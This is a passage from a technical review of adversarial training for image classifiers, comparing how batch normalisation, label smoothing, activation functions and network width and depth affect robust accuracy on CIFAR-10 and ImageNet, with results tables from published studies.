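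Xie and Yuille reduced the mismatch by training with the running averages for the last ten epochs. This raised accuracy under their 2,000-step attack by 3.0 percentage points for the network trained only on adversarial images. No experiment in this report repeats this on CIFAR-10.

Adjusting the batch-normalisation layers alone can change clean accuracy a lot. When Xie and Yuille retrained only these layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images, clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining only these layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images gave no robustness on ImageNet, but Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) got moderate robustness this way on CIFAR-10 in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*.

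### Removing batch normalisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, replaced batch normalisation with a constraint on the weights that keeps signals in a stable range. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Accuracy under two AutoAttack components (%) |
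|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| Without | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

(The abstract gives 23.56% instead of 22.45%.) The gain in clean accuracy is large, but both networks trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images, the setup that causes problems for shared batch normalisation. The comparison does not include plain PGD training, so it does not show that removing batch normalisation would help there.

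The gain in robustness is less certain, because it shrinks from 8.9 points under PGD to 3.1 under the stronger attacks, and the test omitted AutoAttack's other two components, FAB and Square Attack. Rebuffi and colleagues say that removing batch normalisation hurts robustness to stronger attacks, citing a discussion on the method's code page. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that removing batch-normalisation layers improved robustness but noticeably reduced test accuracy, in experiments on limiting how much each layer can amplify its input. The effect on clean accuracy therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

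### Gaussian or uniform starting noise

TRADES starts the attack from Gaussian noise, while the code of Rice and colleagues starts it from uniform noise. The difference probably matters little with ten steps of 2 levels each, because they can reach either edge of the permitted range from any start. With a single step, the final perturbation depends much more on the start.

Xie and Yuille sometimes started the attack at the clean image instead of always at a random point, and saw little change. But the networks in that comparison scored below 4% under the 2,000-step attack, so their robustness could hardly have fallen further. No experiment described here directly compares Gaussian with uniform noise.

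### A limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255

The TRADES code rounds the perturbation limit of 8/255 (0.03137) to 0.031, which is 7.905 pixel levels instead of 8, or 1.2% less. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with TRADES, using five seeds for each limit. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255.

The difference of 0.34 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. It is also close to the 0.37 points expected from a change of 0.095 levels, since accuracy falls from about 85% without an attack to 54% at the full limit, or roughly 3.9 points per level. The released TRADES network's 53.08% under AutoAttack was measured at 0.031, so it would probably score a few tenths of a point lower at 8/255.

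Rounding the limit also changes what the score means for ordinary image files, which store whole levels. If the limit is 7.905 levels, an attacker who has to save the result as such a file can change each value by at most 7.

### Input normalisation and clipping

Many programs rescale images before passing them to the network, by subtracting the dataset's mean colour and dividing by its standard deviation. If the attack works on rescaled images, its limit must also be divided by that standard deviation, which on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. A programmer who uses 8/255 without dividing it allows changes of only about 2 levels instead of 8. If robust accuracy falls by 3.9 points per level, a network with a true robust accuracy of 54% would appear to have about 78%. Making the rescaling the network's first layer avoids the error, because the attack then works on the original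 colour values.

Clipping to the valid colour range is a separate step from clipping to the perturbation limit. With a limit of 8, an attack could lower a colour value of 3 to −5, which no image can contain, so it has to stop at 0. A test that omits this step lets the attacker use impossible images and may underestimate robustness. Clipping can also cause errors when images have been rescaled so that values below the mean are negative. Clipping these images to the range from 0 to 1 sets every negative value to 0, which now represents the mean, and this can alter an image far beyond the limit.

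No study described here, including that of Pang and colleagues, measured the effect of input normalisation or clipping. When the code handles both correctly, there is no obvious reason to expect a large effect. Mistakes in handling them are harder to rule out, because a paper that reports a perturbation limit of 8/255 may not specify whether the code applied it before or after normalisation.

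## Label smoothing and soft labels: real gains and false ones

Label smoothing moves some of a training label's probability from the correct class to the others, and it adds almost no computation. Researchers first promoted smoothing and related penalties as faster substitutes for adversarial training, but much of the robustness they reported disappeared under stronger attacks. Researchers later added smoothing to adversarial training, where it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by up to about 0.8 points.

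### The score gap that smoothed labels favour

With $N$ classes and a smoothing coefficient $\alpha$, the usual formula gives the correct class $y$ and each wrong class $j$ the target probabilities

$$p_y = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{N}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

With ten classes and a coefficient of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01.

The network's raw class scores $z$, also called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{z}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when these probabilities equal the targets, which happens when

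$$z_y - z_j = \ln\frac{p_y}{p_j} = \ln\left(1+\frac{N(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

For ten classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91 (about 4.5) at a smoothing of 0.1, or by ln 16 (about 2.8) at 0.4. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets.

The same coefficient can give slightly different targets in different papers. Stutz and colleagues divided all of $\alpha$ among the nine wrong classes, so 0.1 leaves the correct class with 0.90 and the best gap is ln 81, or about 4.4. They smoothed the labels only for the weight update and kept hard labels for the training attack. This could matter because the smoothed loss has zero gradient at its best gap, so an attack on that loss would have little gradient to follow.

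### How a flatter loss can mislead an attack

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimated the smallest perturbation that makes class $j$ overtake the correct class. If the scores change linearly around the image, it is

$$\epsilon_L \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead by changing every colour value at once. Halving all the scores halves both, so a smaller lead does not by itself make a network more or less robust. Smoothing helps only if the denominator shrinks proportionally more than the lead. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does this on MNIST, and hoped to get the same effect with less computation by shrinking the scores directly.

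However, the formula uses the slope at the image itself. A penalty can flatten the scores there without moving the decision boundary, and leave a bumpy loss surface in between. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work when the slope is small. It is more likely to fail when the gradient leads it to the top of a nearby bump, where the network's answer is still correct.

Smoothing may also make the attack less focused. If $q_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$, the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows is

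$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} q_j\,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y).$$

Smoothed labels push the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, so the attack is directed at raising all nine of their probabilities at once, although raising one is enough to change the decision.

### Penalties as a substitute for adversarial training

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews three penalties on class scores (logits) that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of an image and its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unaltered images, which often show different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large scores directly. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no adversarial examples, so they avoid most of the computation that adversarial training requires.

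*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) points out that adversarial pairing also shrinks the scores to some extent. Halving all the scores cuts the squared difference between the two sets to a quarter, so the network can reduce the penalty without making its predictions more stable.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports that the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with adversarial logit pairing fell to 0.6% under a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong class. This network was trained on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

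In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three penalties. They tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack from many random points. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual, so even PGD training scores low. "Mixed training" uses equal parts clean and adversarial images.

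| Training | MNIST, default PGD (%) | MNIST, strongest PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, default PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Mixed training | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Mixed training with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| PGD training | 95.2 | 88.0 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
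| PGD training with adversarial pairing | 96.6 | 85.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked 11 points more robust than PGD training under the default ten-step attack but was 5 points less robust under the strongest attack.

Adversarial pairing still gave a small gain when Mosbach and colleagues added it to mixed training, but not when they added it to PGD training. The pattern was similar on Tiny ImageNet, where pairing added 4.1 points to mixed training and 0.2 points to PGD training. Pairing may therefore mostly make up for the smaller number of adversarial images in mixed training. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gain is real or comes from a distorted loss surface.

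A year later, Shafahi and colleagues claimed that label smoothing and logit squeezing could match or beat adversarial training if Gaussian noise was also added to the training images. On CIFAR-10, they reported about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. Without the noise, smoothing slightly reduced robustness, and a squeezed MNIST network had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 76.08% with noise.

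These results closely resemble the earlier ones. One of the later squeezed MNIST networks scored 72.44% under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% that the similar network of Mosbach and colleagues scored before the stronger search reduced it to 5.0%. Mosbach and colleagues did not test the later networks, so the resemblance is a good reason to doubt the 50% claim but does not refute it. Pang and colleagues also cite work in which attacks with more steps, or attacks designed for the defence, defeated networks that combined smoothing with ordinary training.

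### Smoothing added to adversarial training

When label smoothing is added to adversarial training, the network still learns from attacked images. Pang and colleagues added it to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and got these results.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, ten-step PGD (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-10, ten-step PGD (%) | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
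| 0.1 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

All eight smoothed networks beat their baseline under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy hardly changed. At a smoothing of 0.2, the gains were 0.69 and 0.81 points. Each result comes from a single run. If these runs vary between seeds as much as the TRADES runs in the same study, the gains are at least twice the standard deviation of a difference between two runs. Smoothing therefore probably gives a small real improvement.

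On the WRN-34-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD kept rising up to a label smoothing of 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2. Someone who tuned the coefficient with PGD alone would choose too much smoothing.

The gain also shrinks in stronger configurations. On a WRN-34-20 with a smooth activation function, label smoothing of 0.1 changed accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.02 points, and 0.2 reduced it by 0.25 points.

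Stutz and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.6 points on an early-stopped ResNet-18, but that is only six of their 1,000 test images. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3 and report no further improvement above 0.3.

Late in training, smoothing mainly made the network less confident in its wrong answers, without correcting many of them. The loss under attack therefore overstates the benefit of smoothing.

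### Tests for gradient masking

Pang and colleagues warn that smoothing can mask gradients, and tested the ResNet-18 networks with several attacks. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. RayS uses only the predicted class, without gradients. SPSA estimates the gradient from changes in the loss at random nearby points.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | No smoothing | Smoothing 0.2 | Smoothing 0.4 |
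|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD, cross-entropy | 53.58 | 54.22 | 54.13 |
| 1,000-step PGD, cross-entropy | 52.31 | 52.92 | 52.96 |
| 1,000-step PGD, C&W loss | 50.55 | 50.90 | 50.44 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51 | 49.20 | 48.83 |
| RayS | 53.34 | 53.66 | 53.40 |
| SPSA | 61.69 | 61.93 | 61.53 |

With label smoothing of 0.2, accuracy rose under all six attacks, by 0.24 to 0.69 points. At 0.4, it rose by more than half a point under both cross-entropy attacks, but the changes under the other four ranged from −0.16 to +0.32 points. The improvement at 0.2 therefore looks real, while part of the apparent improvement at 0.4 probably comes from the use of cross-entropy loss in the attacks.

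**The gap between PGD and AutoAttack.** AutoAttack is stronger than ten-step PGD on any network, so a gap between them suggests gradient masking only if it is larger than the gap without label smoothing. On the ResNet-18, the gap was 5.1 points without smoothing, 5.0 with smoothing of 0.2 and 5.3 with 0.4, so there is no sign of serious masking. This comparison can still miss masking that defeats both attacks. The standard version of AutoAttack does not restart its gradient attacks, whereas Mosbach and colleagues used up to 10,000 restarts on MNIST.

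**Gradient-free attacks.** Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack beating PGD as a symptom of gradient masking. Failure to beat PGD proves little, because gradient-free attacks are often weaker. SPSA left the unsmoothed ResNet-18 with 61.69% accuracy, 11 points more than PGD with the C&W loss. On the squeezed MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues, a single run of SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts reduced it to 5.0%. SPSA never computes a gradient directly, but it still needs a loss surface that guides it toward adversarial examples.

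Increasing the attack from 10 to 1,000 steps, with five restarts in each case, reduced accuracy by 1.2 points both without label smoothing and with smoothing of 0.2. But an attack stuck at a local maximum of the loss may stay there however long it runs, so it also needs different step sizes and starting points. On Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing, more and larger steps reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 restarts reduced it to 1.7%.

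**Other attack losses.** After 1,000 steps, switching from cross-entropy to the C&W loss reduced accuracy by 1.8 points without smoothing and by 2.5 points with smoothing of 0.4. The larger drop with smoothing fits the idea that smoothing spreads the cross-entropy attack over too many classes. But both losses rely on the same gradients of the scores, so both can fail on the same network. The squeezed MNIST network of Shafahi and colleagues scored 76.08% under cross-entropy PGD and 76.28% with the C&W loss, but this agreement is weak evidence about whether restarts would have broken it.

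The same tests are useful beyond smoothing, since masking also inflates scores under MART and appears by chance in some TRADES runs.

### Soft labels from the network itself

Uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, although a blurred photograph of a dog resembles a cat more than a lorry. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take the soft labels from the network's own predictions, a technique called self-distillation. They keep a running average of the weights and use that averaged network as a teacher:

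1. The averaged network scores the clean image. Dividing its scores by a temperature above 1 makes the resulting probabilities $P_t$ more even.
2. A weight $\lambda$ mixes these probabilities with the hard label $y$, so the target is $\lambda P_t + (1-\lambda)y$.
3. If the averaged network prefers a wrong class, $\lambda$ falls by the amount by which that class leads the correct one. The correct class therefore always keeps the highest target probability.

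Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the averaged network gives a dog photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The wrong class leads by 0.2, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.6. The target for dog is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58, and the target for cat is 0.30.

During training on CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 and $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, as the averaged network becomes more reliable. An infinite temperature would make $P_t$ uniform and turn the method into ordinary label smoothing.

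| CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.81 | 52.12 |
| With soft labels | 50.38 | 53.25 |
| With weight averaging | 49.93 | 53.97 |
| With both | 50.85 | 54.10 |
| With weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation | 50.72 | 55.01 |
| With all three | 51.18 | 55.26 |

Soft labels alone added 1.57 points on the ResNet-18 and 1.13 on the WRN-34-10. But the method already keeps an averaged network, which anyone could test instead of the latest weights without extra training. PGD training with weight averaging is therefore a fairer baseline, and the gains over it are 0.92 and 0.13 points. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where the gains are 1.24 and 0.24 points. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18's temperature and mixing weights on the larger network, so tuning them for that network might increase its gains.

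Self-distillation also reduced robust overfitting. With it, the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy fell 3.2 points from the best checkpoint to the final one, compared with 5.6 points for plain PGD training.

### Loss smoothing in fast training against sparse attacks

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied how to train against such attacks with one attack step instead of 20. On CIFAR-10, plain one-step training scored 0.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of sparse attacks, while 20-step training scored 36.2%.

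They attribute this catastrophic overfitting to the one-step attack choosing the wrong pixels. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, catastrophic overfitting comes from perturbations of the wrong size, and several existing remedies adjust the size. Here, scaling down the one-step perturbation did not expose the failure. One network kept at least 69% accuracy at every scale they tried but had 0% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack.

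A small change in the weights can also make a completely different set of pixels the best target. The training gradient then jumps, which makes the weights hard to optimise. Zhong and colleagues give an upper bound on the jump that grows with the distance between the best perturbations before and after the weight change. This distance can be much larger for sparse attacks than for attacks under other limits.

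Their remedy combines soft labels with a TRADES-like loss that covers both clean and attacked images. Soft labels can make training more stable by limiting how fast the loss changes with the weights. The loss depends only on the correct class's probability when the label is hard, but on all the probabilities when it is soft. Since the probabilities cannot all rise or fall together, their effects on the loss partly cancel. This differs from gradient masking, which concerns how the loss changes with the image.

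Zhong and colleagues report that the combination eliminates catastrophic overfitting and narrows the gap to multi-step training. The TRADES-like loss probably explains much of this, since a sparse version of TRADES already scored 31.0% with one step and 61.7% with 20.

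## Activation functions, width and depth

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks in these studies use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero. Several teams tried smoother functions in 2020 and disagreed about whether they make networks more robust. Studies of network size have also reached different conclusions, partly because the benefit of a larger network depends on weight decay and other settings.

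### Slopes at zero

ReLU and two smooth alternatives, Softplus and SiLU, are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{Softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^{x}),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,s(x),$$

where $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so it jumps at zero. The other two slopes change gradually:

$$\mathrm{Softplus}'(x)=s(x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}'(x)=s(x)+x\,s(x)\,(1-s(x)).$$

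Both equal ½ at zero.

The gradient that PGD follows contains these slopes at every layer. Suppose one attack step moves a signal from −0.01 to 0.01. With ReLU, the slope goes from 0 to 1, so a path through the network that contributed nothing to the gradient now contributes fully. With Softplus, the slope only rises from 0.4975 to 0.5025, so the gradient from before the step is still a good approximation after it. PGD can correct a misleading gradient at its next step, but a one-step attack cannot. The weight update also uses gradients that pass through these functions.

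### Large gains on ImageNet

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan et al., 2020) tested this idea on a ResNet-50 with one-step training and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The first experiment kept ReLU itself but computed gradients using the slope of a sharper Softplus that stays close to ReLU.

| Where the smooth slope was used | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 200-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
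| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Training attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight update | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

The smooth slope helped more in the weight update than in the attack, so a stronger training attack explains only part of the gain. Giving the ReLU network a second attack step added just 0.6 points.

Replacing ReLU completely helped more. The sharper Softplus reached 38.7% and SiLU reached 42.3%, with 69.7% clean accuracy. Unlike ReLU, these functions also give nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To check whether this explained the gains, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it reached 40.3%.

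They also varied $\alpha$ in ELU, which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for negative ones. ELU is smooth only when $\alpha$ is 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 reduced accuracy under attack from 41.1% to 33.2%, while CELU, a version that stays smooth for every $\alpha$, lost at most 0.5 points. This is good evidence that smoothness helps, although a larger $\alpha$ also makes ELU steeper than CELU just below zero.

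### Small and inconsistent gains on CIFAR-10

The table shows how many points of robust accuracy each activation function gained or lost relative to ReLU. Pang and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues both trained with ten attack steps. The first column uses 200-step PGD, the second uses ten-step PGD, and the last two use the combined attacks of Gowal and colleagues.

| Function | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (Xie and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Pang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | Same, with 500,000 extra images |
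|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | +9.3 | – | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| Softplus | +5.7 (sharper version) | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.58 |
| GELU | – | −1.37 | −0.14 | +0.96 |
| ELU | +8.1 | −1.50 | −1.60 | −1.93 |
| Leaky ReLU | – | −0.33 | +0.20 | +0.14 |

GELU is a smooth function similar to SiLU. Leaky ReLU gives negative inputs a small slope instead of none, so it still has a kink at zero, but it beat Softplus in both of Gowal and colleagues' settings. They concluded that SiLU works best but that smoothness does not help in general. SiLU's gain is more convincing with extra images. Without them, it is modest (0.60 points in their table, 0.8 in their text), and the ReLU baseline has a standard deviation of 0.23 points between runs.

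The 0.72-point gain from Softplus on the ResNet-18 is even less certain. ELU and CELU are the same function when $\alpha$ is 1, but their scores in the same experiment differ by 0.71 points. If Pang and colleagues used that value for both, that difference is noise, and the Softplus gain could be too. On a PGD-trained WRN-34-10, Softplus raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.51 points but lowered ten-step PGD accuracy by 0.16. In four comparisons on TRADES networks, its effect on AutoAttack accuracy ranged from −0.44 to +0.08 points. Pang and colleagues infer that small networks benefit more from smooth functions.

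The number of attack steps may account for part of the difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But results were still mixed when Xie and colleagues used one-step training on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Compared with ReLU, Softplus gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack and GELU gained 0.7, while SiLU and ELU did significantly worse. Error on the training images was also 4.1 points higher with SiLU than with ReLU, and 10.6 points higher with ELU, so these two networks had trouble fitting the training images, which different settings might have fixed.

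Another possible explanation is that the ImageNet network underfitted. Its training loss was 2.71 with ReLU and fell to 2.59 when the weight update used the smooth slope. Easier optimisation should help a network that fits its training images poorly more than one that already overfits them, as PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks do. SiLU's larger gain when training includes extra images is consistent with this.

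### A ranking that depends on weight decay

ELU scored 1.5 points lower than ReLU in Pang and colleagues' experiment, but it was trained with a weight decay of 0.00005 because it did much worse at ReLU's 0.0005. In an ablation that changed only the activation function, ELU would look far worse than ReLU at 0.0005 but might look better at 0.00005. On a WRN-34-10 with ReLU, reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by about 7 points. If the ResNet-18 lost as much, ReLU would score about 46%, compared with 52.08% for ELU. Comparing the scores at different weight decays doesn't settle the ranking either, because ELU might do better still at a value between the two.

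In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU on networks of many sizes. They chose a weight decay for each function from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. With 100 epochs of TRADES, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases across three datasets. With 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging, SiLU was ahead on CIFAR-10. The best activation function depends on the training recipe, even after a search over weight decay.

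They also found that smooth functions work well only if weight decay leaves out the scale and offset of batch normalisation. They did not explain why, but the shapes of the functions suggest a reason. Weight decay normally pulls the scale towards zero, which shrinks the signals entering the activation function. For ReLU this hardly matters, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $c$, and the next batch-normalisation layer can largely undo the shrinkage. Smooth functions change character near zero, where

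$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)\approx \frac{x}{2}+\frac{x^2}{4},\qquad \mathrm{ELU}(x)\approx x,\qquad \tanh(x)\approx x.$$

Smaller signals make these functions almost linear, and a network needs nonlinear functions to form complicated decision boundaries. This may be why ELU, CELU and tanh did badly with strong weight decay on the ResNet-18. This does not fully explain SELU's results, because SELU has a kink at zero. The effect also seems to vary between networks, since ELU lost only 1.6 points on Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, where the default weight decay was 0.0005.

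### What a larger network adds

Gowal and colleagues ran PGD training on Wide ResNets of four depths and three widths. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained without extra images under their combined attacks.

| Layers | Width factor 10 (%) | Width factor 15 (%) | Width factor 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 |
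| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 |

The largest network beat the smallest by 2.4 points. Adding depth improved robustness with fewer extra weights than adding width. Going from 28 to 46 layers at width 10 added 1.2 points with about 1.75 times as many weights, while doubling the width at 28 layers added 1.0 point with about four times as many. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are nearly equal in size and took about the same time to train, but the deeper network was 0.96 points more robust. Differences between neighbouring cells are less reliable, because most results are the better of only two runs.

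Pang and colleagues doubled the width of a WRN-34-10 and gained 1.07 points under AutoAttack, from 52.19% to 53.26%. Weight decay had a much larger effect. The narrower network with a weight decay of 0.0005 beat the wider one with 0.0002 by 3.2 points, although the wider one has four times as many weights. The gain from doubling the width also depended on weight decay and on the batch-normalisation mode during the attack.

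| Points under AutoAttack from doubling the width | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, train mode | +0.31 | +1.07 |
| TRADES, train mode | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| TRADES, eval mode | −0.95 | +0.59 |

In all three rows, the wider network benefited more from the higher weight decay, though PGD training also gained 1.15 points from the extra width at a weight decay of 0.0001. These are mostly single runs, so several of the differences could be noise.

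Size mattered more in Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. With ReLU, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 33.0% to 39.4%, still below the 42.3% that a ResNet-50 reached with SiLU. The same increase in depth added only 3.7 points with SiLU, so the gains from depth and activation function overlap.

### Why wider networks may need stronger regularisation

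*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) splits robustness into clean accuracy and what the paper terms perturbation stability, much as TRADES does. Perturbation stability is the share of images whose prediction no permitted perturbation changes. If a network classifies a dog as a cat under every permitted perturbation, its prediction is stable but wrong, so the image does not count towards robust accuracy.

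One study trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10, using the original TRADES schedule. Wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability. Robust accuracy was slightly lower at a width factor of 10 than at 5, because the loss of stability outweighed the gain in clean accuracy.

Their explanation is based on how steeply the loss changes with the image. If the loss has a steepest slope of $\Lambda$ within the permitted range, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can raise it by at most $\epsilon\Lambda$. Using a theory of very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, they argue that $\Lambda$ grows with width when the strength of the stability penalty (beta in TRADES) is fixed.

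Researchers often tune beta on a small network and reuse the value on a large one. If Wu and colleagues are right, the penalty is then too weak for the large network, and the results understate how well it can perform. Retuning on the large network is slow, so they propose a method that automatically raises beta with width.

Weight decay may also explain part of their result. The original TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002. At that value, Pang and colleagues found that doubling the width of TRADES networks helped little or even hurt. At 0.0005, with the same beta, the wider networks did slightly better. A wide network may therefore need a larger beta, a larger weight decay, or both. Training networks of several widths with every combination of beta and weight decay values would show which matters more.

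Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar argument from theory. For a simple network with random Gaussian weights, they bound how fast the output can change with the input by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width if $\sigma_j$ stays fixed. However, standard initialisation makes $\sigma_j$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_{j-1}}$, which cancels the effect of width when all layers are equally wide. The bound also grows exponentially with depth, yet the deeper networks of Gowal and colleagues were more robust. It is an upper limit on sensitivity and says little about how sensitive a trained network really is.

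### Where the layers go

A Wide ResNet has three stages, each working on a smaller version of the image than the last. The standard WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues used PGD training on all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. The standard design ranked 45th in accuracy under 20-step PGD. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and about half as many weights as the standard design. Among networks with about 20 million weights, accuracy varied by about 6 points.

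The best of 125 results will be partly due to luck. If all the networks were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the highest score would still be about 0.65 points above the mean. That is far less than the 6-point spread, and the five best networks all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. The benefit of a small last stage therefore looks real. Narrowing that stage from width factor 10 to 4 worked about as well as removing blocks. It is less certain which network is best, especially because the ranking did not use AutoAttack.

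*RobArch* (2023) reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet. It started from a ResNet-50, which has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages, and found the best proportions to be 5, 8, 13 and 1.

Huang, Lu and colleagues varied the depth and width of each stage in 855 networks and also recommend a small last stage. They then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. Robustness peaked when the number of blocks divided by the number of blocks plus the width factors, both summed over the three stages, was about 0.7. For a WRN-34-10, this ratio is 15/(15+30), or 0.33, so by this measure the usual networks are much too wide and shallow.

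They combined these proportions with a redesigned block and trained the result with TRADES. Over three seeds, it averaged 54.42% under AutoAttack with 19 million weights, compared with 51.66% for a WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million. However, both networks were trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, and raising that to 0.0005 had added 2.9 points to Pang and colleagues' TRADES-trained WRN-34-10. With a longer recipe and 500,000 extra images, the new network scored 63.70%, only 0.9 points more than Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10. The advantage may be smaller under a stronger recipe, although this last comparison does not isolate the architecture because the networks come from different teams.

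Papers from 2026 still use ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10. This keeps scores comparable with those in earlier work, but a method that does best on these networks may not do best on a deeper, narrower one.

### ConvNeXt against vision transformers

Singh and colleagues trained two similarly sized networks on ImageNet, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-S, changing the training recipe one step at a time. They also tried two versions of the stem, the first layers of the network. The usual patch stem cuts the image into separate squares, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually through overlapping filters. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255. Each row adds one change to the row above.

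| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem (%) | ViT-S, patch stem (%) | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem (%) | ViT-S, convolutional stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
| Start from ordinary training | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
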